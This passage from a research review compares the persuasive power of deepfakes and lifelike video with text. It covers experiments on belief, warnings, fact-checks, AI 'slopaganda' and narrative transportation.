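Across all 72 messages, video's largest advantage over text in changing attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage in raising belief. Age, party and political knowledge made little difference. In a later study for a 2023 thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Wittenberg found that both video and text still had a persuasive effect after several days.

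The attitude gap divided by the belief gap is 0.31 for the adverts and 0.39 for the Covid-19 clips. If video persuades only by making the event more believable, then raising belief by one standard deviation shifts attitudes by about a third of a standard deviation. If vividness also persuades people directly, the effect of belief is smaller.

The title of the 2021 paper calls video's advantage "minimal", and it was small in absolute terms but large relative to the effect of the transcripts. Reading a transcript of an advert shifted agreement by 0.07, while watching the advert shifted it by about 0.15. Wittenberg and colleagues accept that as much as half of video's effect came from something other than the information in it. They add that transcripts are dull to read and that a proper article might have been more persuasive, which would narrow the gap. They tested only authentic adverts and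 news clips, so a deepfake could be more or less persuasive than the videos they used.

### Deepfakes against the same falsehood in text or sound

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested deepfakes in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They worked with technology companies and a professional actor to make deepfakes of politicians in invented scandals, and gave other participants the same scandals as text or audio. The sample was 5,750 Americans, according to the summary *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio*. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that more than 40 per cent believed the invented scandals, but that the text and audio versions convinced people at similar rates. The deepfakes damaged opinions of their targets about as much as other fake news and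 ordinary attack adverts did.

This result is harder to reconcile with the argument for realism than Wittenberg's, because the lifelike version had no clear advantage even in belief. In a second task, participants sorting real videos from fakes often dismissed a real video as a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Realism evidently mattered little when viewers disliked the content.

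An earlier experiment found that a deepfake can leave viewers unsure whether a statement is real without making them more likely to believe it. Participants watched a fake Barack Obama insult Donald Trump, and some saw a version that went on to explain the trick. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here these deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* reports that people who saw the versions without the explanation were no more likely than those who saw it to think Obama had really said the insult, but were much more likely to be unsure.

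Groh and colleagues found that lifelike detail can even help people detect a fabrication. In their first experiment, 501 recruited participants judged speeches by Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Participants were right 57 per cent of the time with a transcript, 64 per cent with silent video, 81 per cent with audio and 86 per cent with video and sound. From a transcript, people can judge only whether the words sound like something the politician would say, while in a recording they can also notice an odd voice or a mouth that moves wrongly.

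That advantage depends on mistakes that forgers can fix. When the same research team made new deepfakes in 2023, participants spotted 83 per cent of those with a voice actor but only 72 per cent of those with a synthetic voice. The participants in all these tests were also looking for fakes, which people usually aren't.

Newer tools leave fewer clues that a video is fake. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested 87 people on 36 clips showing history, film and nature, half of them genuine and half generated by Veo 3, LTX Video or Wan VACE. Viewers recognised AI clips made from a still image 79 per cent of the time, but those made from a written prompt only 43 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They also labelled more than a third of the genuine clips as AI-generated. Better fakes therefore make it easier to pass off an invented scene as real, but they also lead people to distrust real footage.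 As that distrust spreads, people will probably rely less on the mental shortcut that video can be trusted.

### What visible flaws cost a fake

Wegmann and colleagues tested realism directly by keeping a video's words the same and degrading its picture or sound. Their three experiments, with 1,053 Americans, used a lesson on viruses from an unknown presenter. In the first, a ghostly double image lowered the lesson's credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second, the double image and a one-second delay in the sound lowered credibility compared with a slight echo, but not clearly compared with the untouched video.

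The third experiment used real deepfake technology. Participants saw the original recording or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. Credibility fell from 6.18 for the original to 5.64 for the version with both, a drop of about half a standard deviation. Neither the synthetic face nor the synthetic voice alone made a reliable difference. Participants learned as much from the version with both as from the original.

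Processing fluency does not explain the drop in trust, because participants found the deepfake about as easy to follow as the original. Suspicion is a likelier cause. Fifty-four per cent of those who saw the full deepfake thought that somebody had altered the video, against 14 per cent of those who saw the original, and people who suspected alteration gave lower credibility ratings. Distrust may also partly explain the suspicion, since viewers who distrust a lesson may start to look for signs of editing. Even among those who watched the original, only 47 per cent were willing to say that it was unaltered.

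A deepfake with visible flaws still scored 5.64 out of 7, which left limited room for a perfect one to score higher. But the lesson was accurate and uncontroversial, and viewers might have been less forgiving of flaws in a deepfake of a politician confessing to a crime. The experiments date from 2023 and used one video for each condition. They tested the early links of the chain, credibility and learning, and did not measure attitudes.

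### AI video in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 address persuasion more directly. In *Let's Get Reel*, Rosendorf and three co-authors tested whether AI video would make survey experiments on international relations more effective. Researchers in that field usually describe a situation in a few lines and ask what the government should do. The team presented its material as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text or a short text, and measured participants' emotions and policy preferences.

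The video did no better than the plain long text and slightly worse than the text with images, although the team had expected it to do best. All three longer versions outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness. This suggests that giving people a fuller account mattered more than showing it on video. The longer versions presumably contained more information as well as more words, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two made the difference.

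This experiment bears directly on the dispute over realism and storytelling, because the video was current and the competing text was written to be read. It is a limited test of the realism heuristic, though, because participants in this kind of survey usually know that the situation is hypothetical, and a video has little chance to persuade by seeming genuine if nobody has to decide whether it is. The experiment mainly tests vividness, and vivid moving pictures added nothing to a detailed description. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a review, suggests that readers have to keep imagining the scene for themselves, while watching takes little mental effort, which may explain the result.

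In June 2026, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, by Amacher, Banner and colleagues, reported a comparison of real and synthetic video at Utah Valley University. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional federal housing scheme, then showed each of them one of four short videos, in which a real or synthetic speaker argued for or against the scheme. Participants answered the voting question again before learning that the video might have been a deepfake.

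Among people who had seen a synthetic video, 58.7 per cent thought it was real, 16.4 per cent recognised it as a deepfake, and the rest were unsure. Real and synthetic speakers changed opinions by similar amounts, and viewers rated them similarly trustworthy and knowledgeable. Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes can influence political opinion as effectively as authentic media.

The detection figures support the claim that a synthetic speaker can pass for a real one, but they don't show that looking real is what persuades people. Both kinds of video looked real and made the same argument, so they would have the same effect whether the argument or the lifelike face caused all of the persuasion. Separating these explanations would take a third group that read the argument, and perhaps a fourth that heard it from a cartoon character.

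It isn't certain that the videos persuaded anyone, because the study had no group that answered twice without watching anything. It also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so two steps away from the speaker's position counted the same as two steps towards it. People often answer the same question a little differently a few minutes later, and this measure would count that as an effect of the video.

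The study was also too small to rule out modest differences. If half of the participants saw a synthetic video, the margin of error on the comparison was about ±0.16 standard deviations. The advantage of video over text in Wittenberg's experiments, 0.08 to 0.11, would be smaller than that margin.

### One false claim in three forms

Weikmann and colleagues compared the main ways of deceiving people with video. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The post contained a clip of up to 25 seconds from an interview in which she talked about Christian values in Europe. One group saw the clip with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption claiming she had openly admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome.

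One of these groups saw decontextualised footage, in which the false caption was the only deception. Another group saw a cheapfake, in which the researchers had spliced in audio from other interviews where von der Leyen said that Christian refugees were welcome. The last group saw a deepfake. A voice imitator spoke an invented sentence saying that refugees of "this religion" were particularly welcome, and a phone app matched von der Leyen's lips to it.

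| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that von der Leyen favours Christian refugees | Von der Leyen's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

All scales run from 1 to 7. (The article prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but the confidence intervals for its gaps with the other three versions all imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

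The deepfake was clearly the least credible version, but people who saw it were more likely to believe the false claim than people who saw the accurate post, and they thought worse of von der Leyen. False belief was highest among people who saw the cheapfake, though the difference from the deepfake was well within chance. In a further analysis, Weikmann and colleagues found no evidence that credibility mediated the effect on belief. These results fit poorly with the proposed chain, in which a fake has to seem genuine before it can have any other effect.

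They suggest that seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words left a memory that outlasted people's doubts about the clip. A simpler explanation may be that the claim appeared twice in the fakes, in the caption and in speech, but only once in the post with the decontextualised clip. When asked whether the post contained the claim, participants gave an average of 3.60 when the claim was only in the caption, 4.03 for the cheapfake and 4.22 for the deepfake. Some people who saw the real clip may not have taken in the caption.

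The results also do not show that a deepfake works better than a false caption. The caption alone did not produce a statistically reliable change in belief, but its result did not differ reliably from the deepfake's. The false belief appeared on only one of four questions, the one that nearly repeated the claim in the post. Participants did not conclude, for example, that EU rules favour refugees from Christian countries.

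### Experiments in which deepfakes misled more people than text

Some evidence does suggest that realism makes false claims more believable. In the health study by Lee and Hameleers, 308 American Facebook users saw either a text post claiming that cold water after a meal causes cancer, a deepfake making the same claim, or an unrelated post about a meteor shower. The claim came from an invented "Dr. Sarah Jones" of the World Health Organization. The researchers made the deepfake by putting a real doctor's face on a research assistant. Only the deepfake reliably raised belief in the claim and two related ones, which averaged 3.10 out of 7 after the deepfake, 2.63 after the text and 2.41 in the unrelated group.

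The study also found that people who cared about cancer prevention were more inclined than others to check the claim when they read it as text, but not when they saw the deepfake. This fits the realism heuristic, since a lifelike doctor should make checking seem less necessary. On average, however, people were equally willing to check the claim in either format. The difference in false belief between deepfake and text was only just statistically significant, and it comes from one video.

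Stronger support comes from an Irish study, *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked an undergraduate without special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, about invented scandals involving Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The 443 participants each saw one invented story among true ones and said whether they remembered each event. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent said they remembered the scandal after reading about it, 14 per cent after an audio or video deepfake, and 25 per cent after a better deepfake from a paid service.

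These figures rise with quality as well as with medium, as one would expect if realism produces belief. Claiming to remember something is also a stronger sign of belief than calling it plausible. But the belief was fragile. When the researchers asked directly whether any of the stories were false, 76 to 78 per cent of participants picked out the invented one, although a third also rejected a true story.

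Better fakes gave more people false memories, but the effect on voting intentions depended on the politician and the story. Hedrih reports that the paid-service deepfake reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23 per cent, while the audio version reduced it by 31 per cent despite planting fewer false memories. The paper's own abstract puts the largest fall at 20 per cent. None of the fakes about McDonald changed voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

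The subject of the falsehood can also matter far more than the medium. In an earlier study by Murphy, participants watched deepfaked scenes from nonexistent film remakes or read descriptions of them. Nearly half claimed to remember the films, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, and the text was as effective as the video at creating false memories. People may find it easier to believe they once heard of a forgettable remake than that they missed a scandal involving their deputy prime minister.

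### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is that most of these studies used very few messages. Wittenberg's team used 72, but the health study used one deepfake, the Austrian study one version of each deception, and the Irish study two stories. Researchers for the US Army warned in 1949 that comparing media requires a sizeable sample of each. The health study may show that deepfakes mislead more than text, or only that the doctor in this deepfake was convincing.

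The fakes also differ in age and quality. The deepfake of Dr. Jones dates from 2021, when face-swapping was much cruder, and Weikmann and colleagues describe their phone app's result as "decent but not flawless". A better fake might have raised both credibility and false belief. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because the crude 2021 deepfake had a larger effect than text, while the 2026 AI video did not.

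Familiarity probably matters too. Viewers didn't know how Dr. Jones normally spoke, and few would have had an opinion about cold water after meals, so they could judge the video by little except how it looked. People can compare a video of Trump or Biden with years of memories of his voice, manner and positions. If this is right, realism should matter most for new subjects and unknown speakers, such as a supposed eyewitness or a local official. The Irish result fits this explanation less well, since both politicians were prominent and the better deepfake still produced four times as many false memories as the text.

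The written version also varied between studies. It was a rote transcript in one, a headline in another and a full account in *Let's Get Reel*, where the long text was clearly more effective than the short one. When an experiment compares a detailed video with a brief text, researchers may therefore mistake the effect of extra detail for the effect of realism. In the Irish study, the video came with a headline and text, so viewers received everything readers did, plus the video.

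The experiments also measure different outcomes. Lifelike media mostly have an advantage in belief and memory, and their advantage in changing attitudes and votes is small, inconsistent or absent. Barari and colleagues found that deepfakes had no advantage in belief either. The link from belief to attitude therefore seems weaker than the link from realism to belief, though realism affects belief less dependably than the realism heuristic suggests.

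### What forced viewing leaves out

David Rand cautioned that the 2021 experiments showed every participant the message, so they couldn't test whether video attracts attention more often than text. All the other experiments have the same limitation. If video does attract more attention, it could do more harm even if it is no more persuasive than text once people pay attention. Rand's co-author Ben Tappin told MIT News that a small persuasive advantage could grow quickly on platforms such as TikTok.

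For political adverts, a transcript shifted agreement by 0.07 of a standard deviation and a video by about 0.15. If, for illustration, five times as many people stopped for the video, its total effect would be 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 for every 0.07 from the transcript, or nearly eleven times as large. The video's greater persuasiveness accounts for a factor of about two, and the assumed difference in attention accounts for the factor of five.

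The evidence that video attracts this much attention is mixed. Wittenberg examined five years of political posts on Facebook and found that videos tended to get more interest than text-based news articles. But when participants in an experiment could choose what to read, watch or share, they showed no consistent preference for video. The gap on Facebook may be partly due to which posts the platform promotes, or which subjects people choose to film.

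Forced viewing may also overstate the effect of video. In the first of the 2021 experiments, 7,982 people agreed to take part, but only 4,629 passed the checks that they could and would play a clip with sound. Outside experiments, many people scroll with the sound off or leave after a few seconds, so they miss most of the content of a political speech.

The evidence on sharing is just as uncertain. In the 2021 experiments, people said they were only slightly more willing to share video, and what they actually share may differ. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of AI-generated and human-made videos on health, the environment and entertainment, with the AI clips made in Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People who overestimated their ability to tell the two apart were more inclined to share. Overconfidence may make people careless about what they share, or confident people may share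 more of everything.

Video in general also attracts attention, and cartoons move and speak just as lifelike footage does. To find out what realism adds, an experimenter would have to put lifelike and animated versions of the same message into a real feed and count how many people stopped, kept watching and shared each one. None of these experiments did that. The Army recruits who preferred real combat footage to re-enactments were already sitting in front of the screen, so their preference doesn't show whether realism makes people stop to watch.

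## Why content known to be fake can still persuade

In the Austrian experiment, the deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen spread a false belief even though viewers found it hard to believe. Psychologists knew of similar results long before AI video. People often keep using false information in their reasoning after a clear and credible correction, which is known as the continued influence effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) cite research showing that jurors also struggle to disregard evidence that a judge has ruled inadmissible.

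Content known to be fake may still persuade people for several reasons. Weikmann and colleagues point out that memories draw on many sources, including books, conversations and pictures, and that people can lose track of which source a memory came from. Even a badly doctored photograph can leave a false memory. Another possible reason is that a correction can leave a gap in someone's mental picture of what happened, according to *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). The gap is uncomfortable, so people keep the false piece until they have something to replace it.

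People may forget a warning that a video is fake, or believe what they saw despite the warning. They may also accept that the video is fake but still think it shows what its subject is really like. For example, someone who already considers a politician corrupt may think an invented bribe accurately represents how that politician behaves.

These explanations predict different results. Forgetting takes time, so it should matter little when people are questioned right after the video. If the cause is a gap in people's account of what happened, naming another culprit should weaken the effect. If people are persuaded because they ignore the warning, the effect should disappear among those who accept it.

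### Confessions flagged as fake

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments in which the warning came before the video, so that viewers could discount it as they watched. In the first, in November 2022, 75 of the 175 American participants read that the video they were about to see had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". They then watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which an invented local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had made it by putting one actor's face on another. The other 100 participants got no warning and saw a control version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

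The warned group's guilt ratings averaged 0.87 and the control group's −0.40, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. The warned group also thought Carter much less suitable for public office. Fifty-two of the 75 agreed that the video was a deepfake, but their guilt ratings also averaged 0.87, so recognising the fake made no visible difference to their verdict. Twenty-eight of the 52 judged Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

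The second experiment, in April 2023, divided 275 Americans into seven groups. Some saw the deepfake, and others saw a genuine recording of an actor delivering the same script. These viewers received either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that the video they would see was a deepfake.

| Video and warning | People | Guilt rating | Rise above control | Rating for "Is it a deepfake?" |
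|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, incriminating words covered | 48 | −0.29 | | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 40 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 1.88 |
| Real recording, no warning | 39 | 2.18 | 2.47 | 0.33 |
| Real recording, general warning | 39 | 1.49 | 1.78 | −0.18 |
| Real recording, specific warning | 38 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 0.97 |

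The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed about 63 per cent of the effect ((2.43 − 0.91) ÷ 2.43) and left about 37 per cent.

Those percentages are rough because the groups were so small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining 0.91 points runs from about 0.2 to 1.6, so the share that remains could be anything from a tenth to two-thirds.

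The general warning reduced guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, although it did not make participants more likely to call the video fake. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who saw the genuine recording. It seems to have made participants warier of video evidence in general, which is why Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings.

These figures also help estimate how much less a video persuades people who recognise it as fake. In the second experiment, 47 people who saw the deepfake after one of the warnings said it was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.43, which is 0.72 above the control group, or about 30 per cent of the effect of the unflagged deepfake. In the earlier model of what realism adds, *b* would then be roughly 30 per cent of *a*, which is clearly above zero but only half the ratio in the invented example. However, the experiment did not randomly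 assign who recognised the fake. People who found the confession unconvincing may have been more inclined to call it a deepfake, in which case 30 per cent is too low.

The third experiment, in September 2024, used newer technology and a milder offence. In a video, Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confessed to her followers that somebody had seen her eating a burger. Generative AI produced the two-minute deepfake version from one three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among 223 British participants, those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning rated Palmer's guilt at 1.04 on average, compared with 2.00 for those who saw a real recording without a warning. Every group heard the confession, so it isn't possible to calculate how much of the 1.04 came from the video. Of the 30 warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake, half still relied on it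 to conclude that Palmer had eaten the burger.

Forgetting can't explain these results, because the questions came within minutes of the warning, but distrust of the warning may explain some of them. When people said why they thought a video was fake, most (80 per cent in the third experiment) mentioned something they had noticed in it, such as a visual flaw, and fewer (20 per cent) mentioned the warning. Distrust doesn't account for the people who agreed that the video was fake and relied on it anyway, though, unless many of them were only mildly suspicious.

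A more serious problem, which Clark and Lewandowsky raise themselves, is that participants may have answered within the story, because Carter was a fictional official in a fictional deepfake. Someone who watches a crime drama will call the murderer guilty without thinking that anybody died. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but these may not be able to reveal it. One participant wrote, "He admitted that he took the money", which would be a natural answer either from someone taken in by the video or from someone following the plot.

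### An accusation from a fabricated witness

Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone in the first experiment read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash that had left a woman with a head injury and broken ribs. The briefing also quoted an invented local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the road and said the driver would be caught.

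A control group of 246 saw no video. The others watched a podcast clip, made with the AI video tool Synthesia, in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. About half of them first read a warning that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so it was far more noticeable than an ordinary label on social media. Participants then described the crash in their own words and answered questions about Whittaker's guilt. Questions on other matters, such as the police response, were included to disguise the purpose of the study.

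The warning substantially reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt, but people who saw the clip after a warning still thought him guiltier than people who had only read the briefing did.

The second experiment used new participants and added a voiceover about the witness. One version introduced her as a respected local doctor, the other as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The socialite version and the warning each lowered guilt ratings, but together they removed only about half of the effect the clip had with the doctor and no warning. The published test statistics imply that the warning alone removed about a third of that effect, much less than the 63 per cent in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment.

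The same statistics imply that the witness's reputation still made a clear difference to people who had seen the warning. Her reputation shouldn't have mattered to anyone who fully accepted that no witness had spoken, so many participants must have either doubted the warning or judged her as a character in a story. The large samples make it very unlikely that the remaining effect is due to chance, but they don't rule out that participants were judging a fictional character.

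Spearing and colleagues favour the explanation that the accusation filled a gap in people's mental picture of events. They note that corrections often remove the effect of false descriptions of someone's character, whereas here the accusation supplied the missing driver in a specific crime. This explanation fits the hit-and-run well but the John Carter case less well, since nothing in his introduction suggested an unsolved crime. Researchers could test it by naming another driver in the warning and checking whether the accusation against Whittaker became less persuasive, which neither experiment did.

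### Politicians damaged by videos that viewers doubted

Experiments using deepfakes of real politicians largely avoid the problem of fiction. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber followed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults over a week in 2021. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivered an extreme speech against immigrants. Petrova reports that participants thought worse of both politicians after watching the deepfakes, even though they found them far less believable than genuine speeches. The deepfakes did not change opinions of the riot.

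Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video. It made them believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. This is close to the continued influence effect, except that a feeling about a person survived the correction, rather than a belief about an event. Most of the damage had gone by the end of the week, which counts against the theory that a warning fades while the message stays, at least over a few days.

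The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician. This fits poorly with the theory that viewers see a fake as true in spirit, because supporters had the least reason to think Pelosi secretly admired the rioters. But opponents' ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall, so the theory may still be right about them. Weikmann and colleagues found that people with stronger anti-immigration views judged von der Leyen more harshly after the deepfake without finding it more credible. They may have thought it captured her real views, or just disliked hearing her welcome refugees.

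Doubting a video is also different from knowing it is fake. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, using deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found a plausible statement much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more damage. Partial belief could produce this result. Suppose viewers give a mild remark a 50 per cent chance of being genuine and an outrageous one a 20 per cent chance, and the outrageous remark would do five times as much damage if genuine. The mild remark then does 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of damage and the outrageous one does 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit, although it convinces fewer people.

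The fact-checks in the study by Hameleers and colleagues are harder to explain this way because they lowered belief without improving ratings. Other fact-checks have worked better. Weikmann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dan on an experiment with an invented politician. Its title describes the harm as "reducible through journalistic fact checks". Participants had no prior opinion of the politician, which may have made the damage easier to undo.

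### Images that never pretend to be recordings

All the videos in these experiments imitated recordings, but much political AI imagery does not. Journalists often call such imagery slopaganda, from "slop", a word for poor-quality AI material. In *Slopagande*, Fines Schlumberger (2026) credits the philosophers Michał Klincewicz and Mark Alfano and the researcher Amir Ebrahimi Fard with defining the term in 2025 as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. Their definition also covers lifelike fakes, but openly artificial content is more useful for separating persuasion from deception.

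*Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai and El-Kholy, 2026) describes an example from the Iran war, an animation called "Khamenei again" that shows Donald Trump as an angry Lego figure. He plays dice in a casino, drifts on a warship above a graveyard of sunken American vessels and sinks into a pile of Epstein files, while a rap track mocks him for sacrificing soldiers. Videos like this one, some made by groups sympathetic to the Iranian government and others by individuals, have together had millions of views.

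Trump also posts such material. On April 13, 2026, he posted an AI image on Truth Social that showed him as a Jesus-like figure in a white robe and red sash, reaching towards a man's forehead as if to heal him. He deleted it after criticism, some of it from his own side. An administration official called it "sacrilegious at best". Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor.

Over the Labor Day weekend, Trump posted another series of pictures, described in *Why AI-generated slopaganda works* (Elgan, 2026). Some showed him attacking the Canadian prime minister during a hockey game, and others showed him in military uniforms. A few showed celebrity critics such as Robert De Niro apparently supporting him. The celebrity pictures could deceive people in the ordinary way, because a viewer might believe that De Niro had changed sides, but few people would think that the hockey fight had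 happened.

Millions of views are evidence of reach but very weak evidence of persuasion. A view count doesn't show how many different people watched, how many of them agreed, or what they thought beforehand. The public reaction to the Jesus image is well documented, but it was largely critical. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

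Elgan is more confident and writes that AI images shift beliefs even when a label identifies them as AI-made. The research Elgan cites dates from 2012, long before such images existed. The experiments on flagged deepfakes are more relevant but still a poor match for the Lego animation. Participants judged whether somebody had committed a particular act, whereas the animation encourages viewers to see Trump as weak without claiming that any particular event happened. The closest evidence may be the effect of *Son of the Gods* on pupils in Geneva, but viewers spend far longer with the characters in a feature film than in a clip of under three minutes.

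These images may mostly express loyalty among people who already agree with them. Somebody who shares a video of Trump sinking into a pile of files probably disliked him already. Al Yafai and El-Kholy write that Trump's own images portray him the way his supporters most enjoy, as strong, patriotic and a bit of a troll. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most political deepfakes in a Purdue University database were not meant to mislead. Many were satire, and many others were meant to improve a candidate's image. *A new face of political advertising* (2025), on synthetic images in that year's German election campaign, also mentions mobilising support.

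This view fits the available facts at least as well as the claim that slopaganda converts people. The images could still do harm, since a picture that changes nobody's opinion might make supporters more willing to vote, donate or threaten an opponent, but evidence for those effects is missing as well. Defenders may also be overlooking such images. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed factcheckers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India and found that the word "deepfakes" had an outsized influence on the kinds of misuse the interviewees expected.

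A Christian can find the Jesus image blasphemous without believing that Trump healed anyone, just as a painting of the same scene might offend. Al Yafai and El-Kholy interpret the anger over the image as a sign that Trump's base now takes his AI pictures literally as well as seriously, but people who didn't take the image literally could have been just as angry.

### Whether realism still matters once people know

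If people judge Carter guilty while knowing that his confession is fake, the video can influence them without deceiving them, though it may still need to look real. The flagged deepfakes had lifelike faces and voices, and a realistic confession may be more memorable than a written one, or harder to discount.

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment gives a hint of this. After the specific warning, the deepfake kept 37 per cent of its effect, while a genuine recording of the same words, falsely labelled a deepfake, kept 64 per cent. People who saw the genuine recording were less willing to accept that it was a deepfake, presumably because they noticed fewer flaws. But the difference in how well the warning worked could be due to chance, and in the third experiment, which used a newer deepfake, the real and fake videos led to similar guilt ratings overall.

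The first hit-and-run experiment supports the same conclusion. Half of the viewers heard the witness speak with a British accent and half with an Indian one. Spearing and colleagues had expected British participants to trust the Indian accent less, but the participants found that version more reliable, were less likely to think it was a deepfake and gave higher guilt ratings after hearing it. The researchers suspect that flaws in an AI voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent, which would mean that the version that sounded more real was also more persuasive.

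A direct test would put the same warning on the same confession in several forms, such as a deepfake, a cartoon and a transcript. If just as much of the effect remained in all three, the words would be responsible for it. If more remained with the deepfake, lifelike detail would matter even to viewers who know the confession never happened.

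## How stories persuade, and the rival case for factual argument

People can know that something is invented and still change their minds because of it. This result looked strange in the deepfake experiments, but researchers who study stories start from it, because readers of a novel already know that its events never happened. They usually explain it in four steps: a story absorbs people's attention, they identify with a character, they raise fewer objections than they would to an argument, and they carry the story's lesson into their beliefs about the real world.

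A rival to both the storytelling and realism explanations comes from recent experiments with chatbots, which suggest that AI persuades people in text mostly by giving them many relevant factual claims, without needing a plot or a picture.

### From absorption to belief

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced a scale for measuring the first step, transportation. Readers rate how far they agree with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", for a total score between 15 and 105. Students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death in a shopping centre. It scored about 74. A rewritten version, in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle, scored 62.

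The story contains no argument about crime or mental illness, but across three experiments, readers who were more absorbed in it thought stabbings were more common and were more inclined to restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients. The differences were modest. In the largest experiment, with 274 students, they were about 0.3 standard deviations on violence and about half that on psychiatric patients. The murder really happened, so nobody had deceived these readers. But one killing is very poor evidence about psychiatric patients in general, and a true story can do persuasive harm if it leads people to an unfair view of a whole group.

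Green and Brock measured objections by asking 69 students to go back over the story and circle any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average, and the others between 10 and 11. Green and Brock relied on the idea that people at first believe whatever they read and disbelieve it only with effort, which absorbed readers have little wish to make. The effect could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing mistakes will find it hard to stay absorbed.

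*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) summarises the theory of resistance, which Slater and Rouner (2002) and Moyer-Gusé (2008) developed further. People who notice an attempt to persuade them tend to react against the pressure and think of counterarguments. A story makes the attempt harder to notice. Identification, which means seeing events from a character's point of view, also creates trust, so people accept ideas from the character that they would otherwise dispute. Green and Appel's (2024) review lists reduced resistance among the possible results of transportation.

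The evidence that characters help persuade readers is weaker. Absorbed readers liked Katie and her older sibling much more than other readers did, but Green and Brock found that this liking explained the link between absorption and belief on only one topic, whether crime pays.

Readers who become absorbed may also differ from other readers in ways that have nothing to do with the story. In a fourth experiment, Green and Brock tried to change absorption directly. They gave students a new story, about a starving boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe, and told some of them to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. These students were less absorbed, scoring 59 against 64, and their beliefs were less in line with the story. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, although looking for hard words could weaken a message in other ways.

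Green and Brock also told some readers that the murder story was a newspaper report, others that it was a short story and, in one experiment, others that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not affect how absorbed readers were and seldom affected their beliefs. This might be because about a third of the students in the first experiment could not say correctly whether they had read fact or fiction. But the result was generally the same in the fourth experiment, where students had to confirm that they understood the label before they started reading.

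### How much stories change people

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. For intentions and behaviour, the same meta-analysis gives 0.17 and 0.23. If the groups are about equal in size, a correlation *r* converts to Cohen's *d* by

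*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

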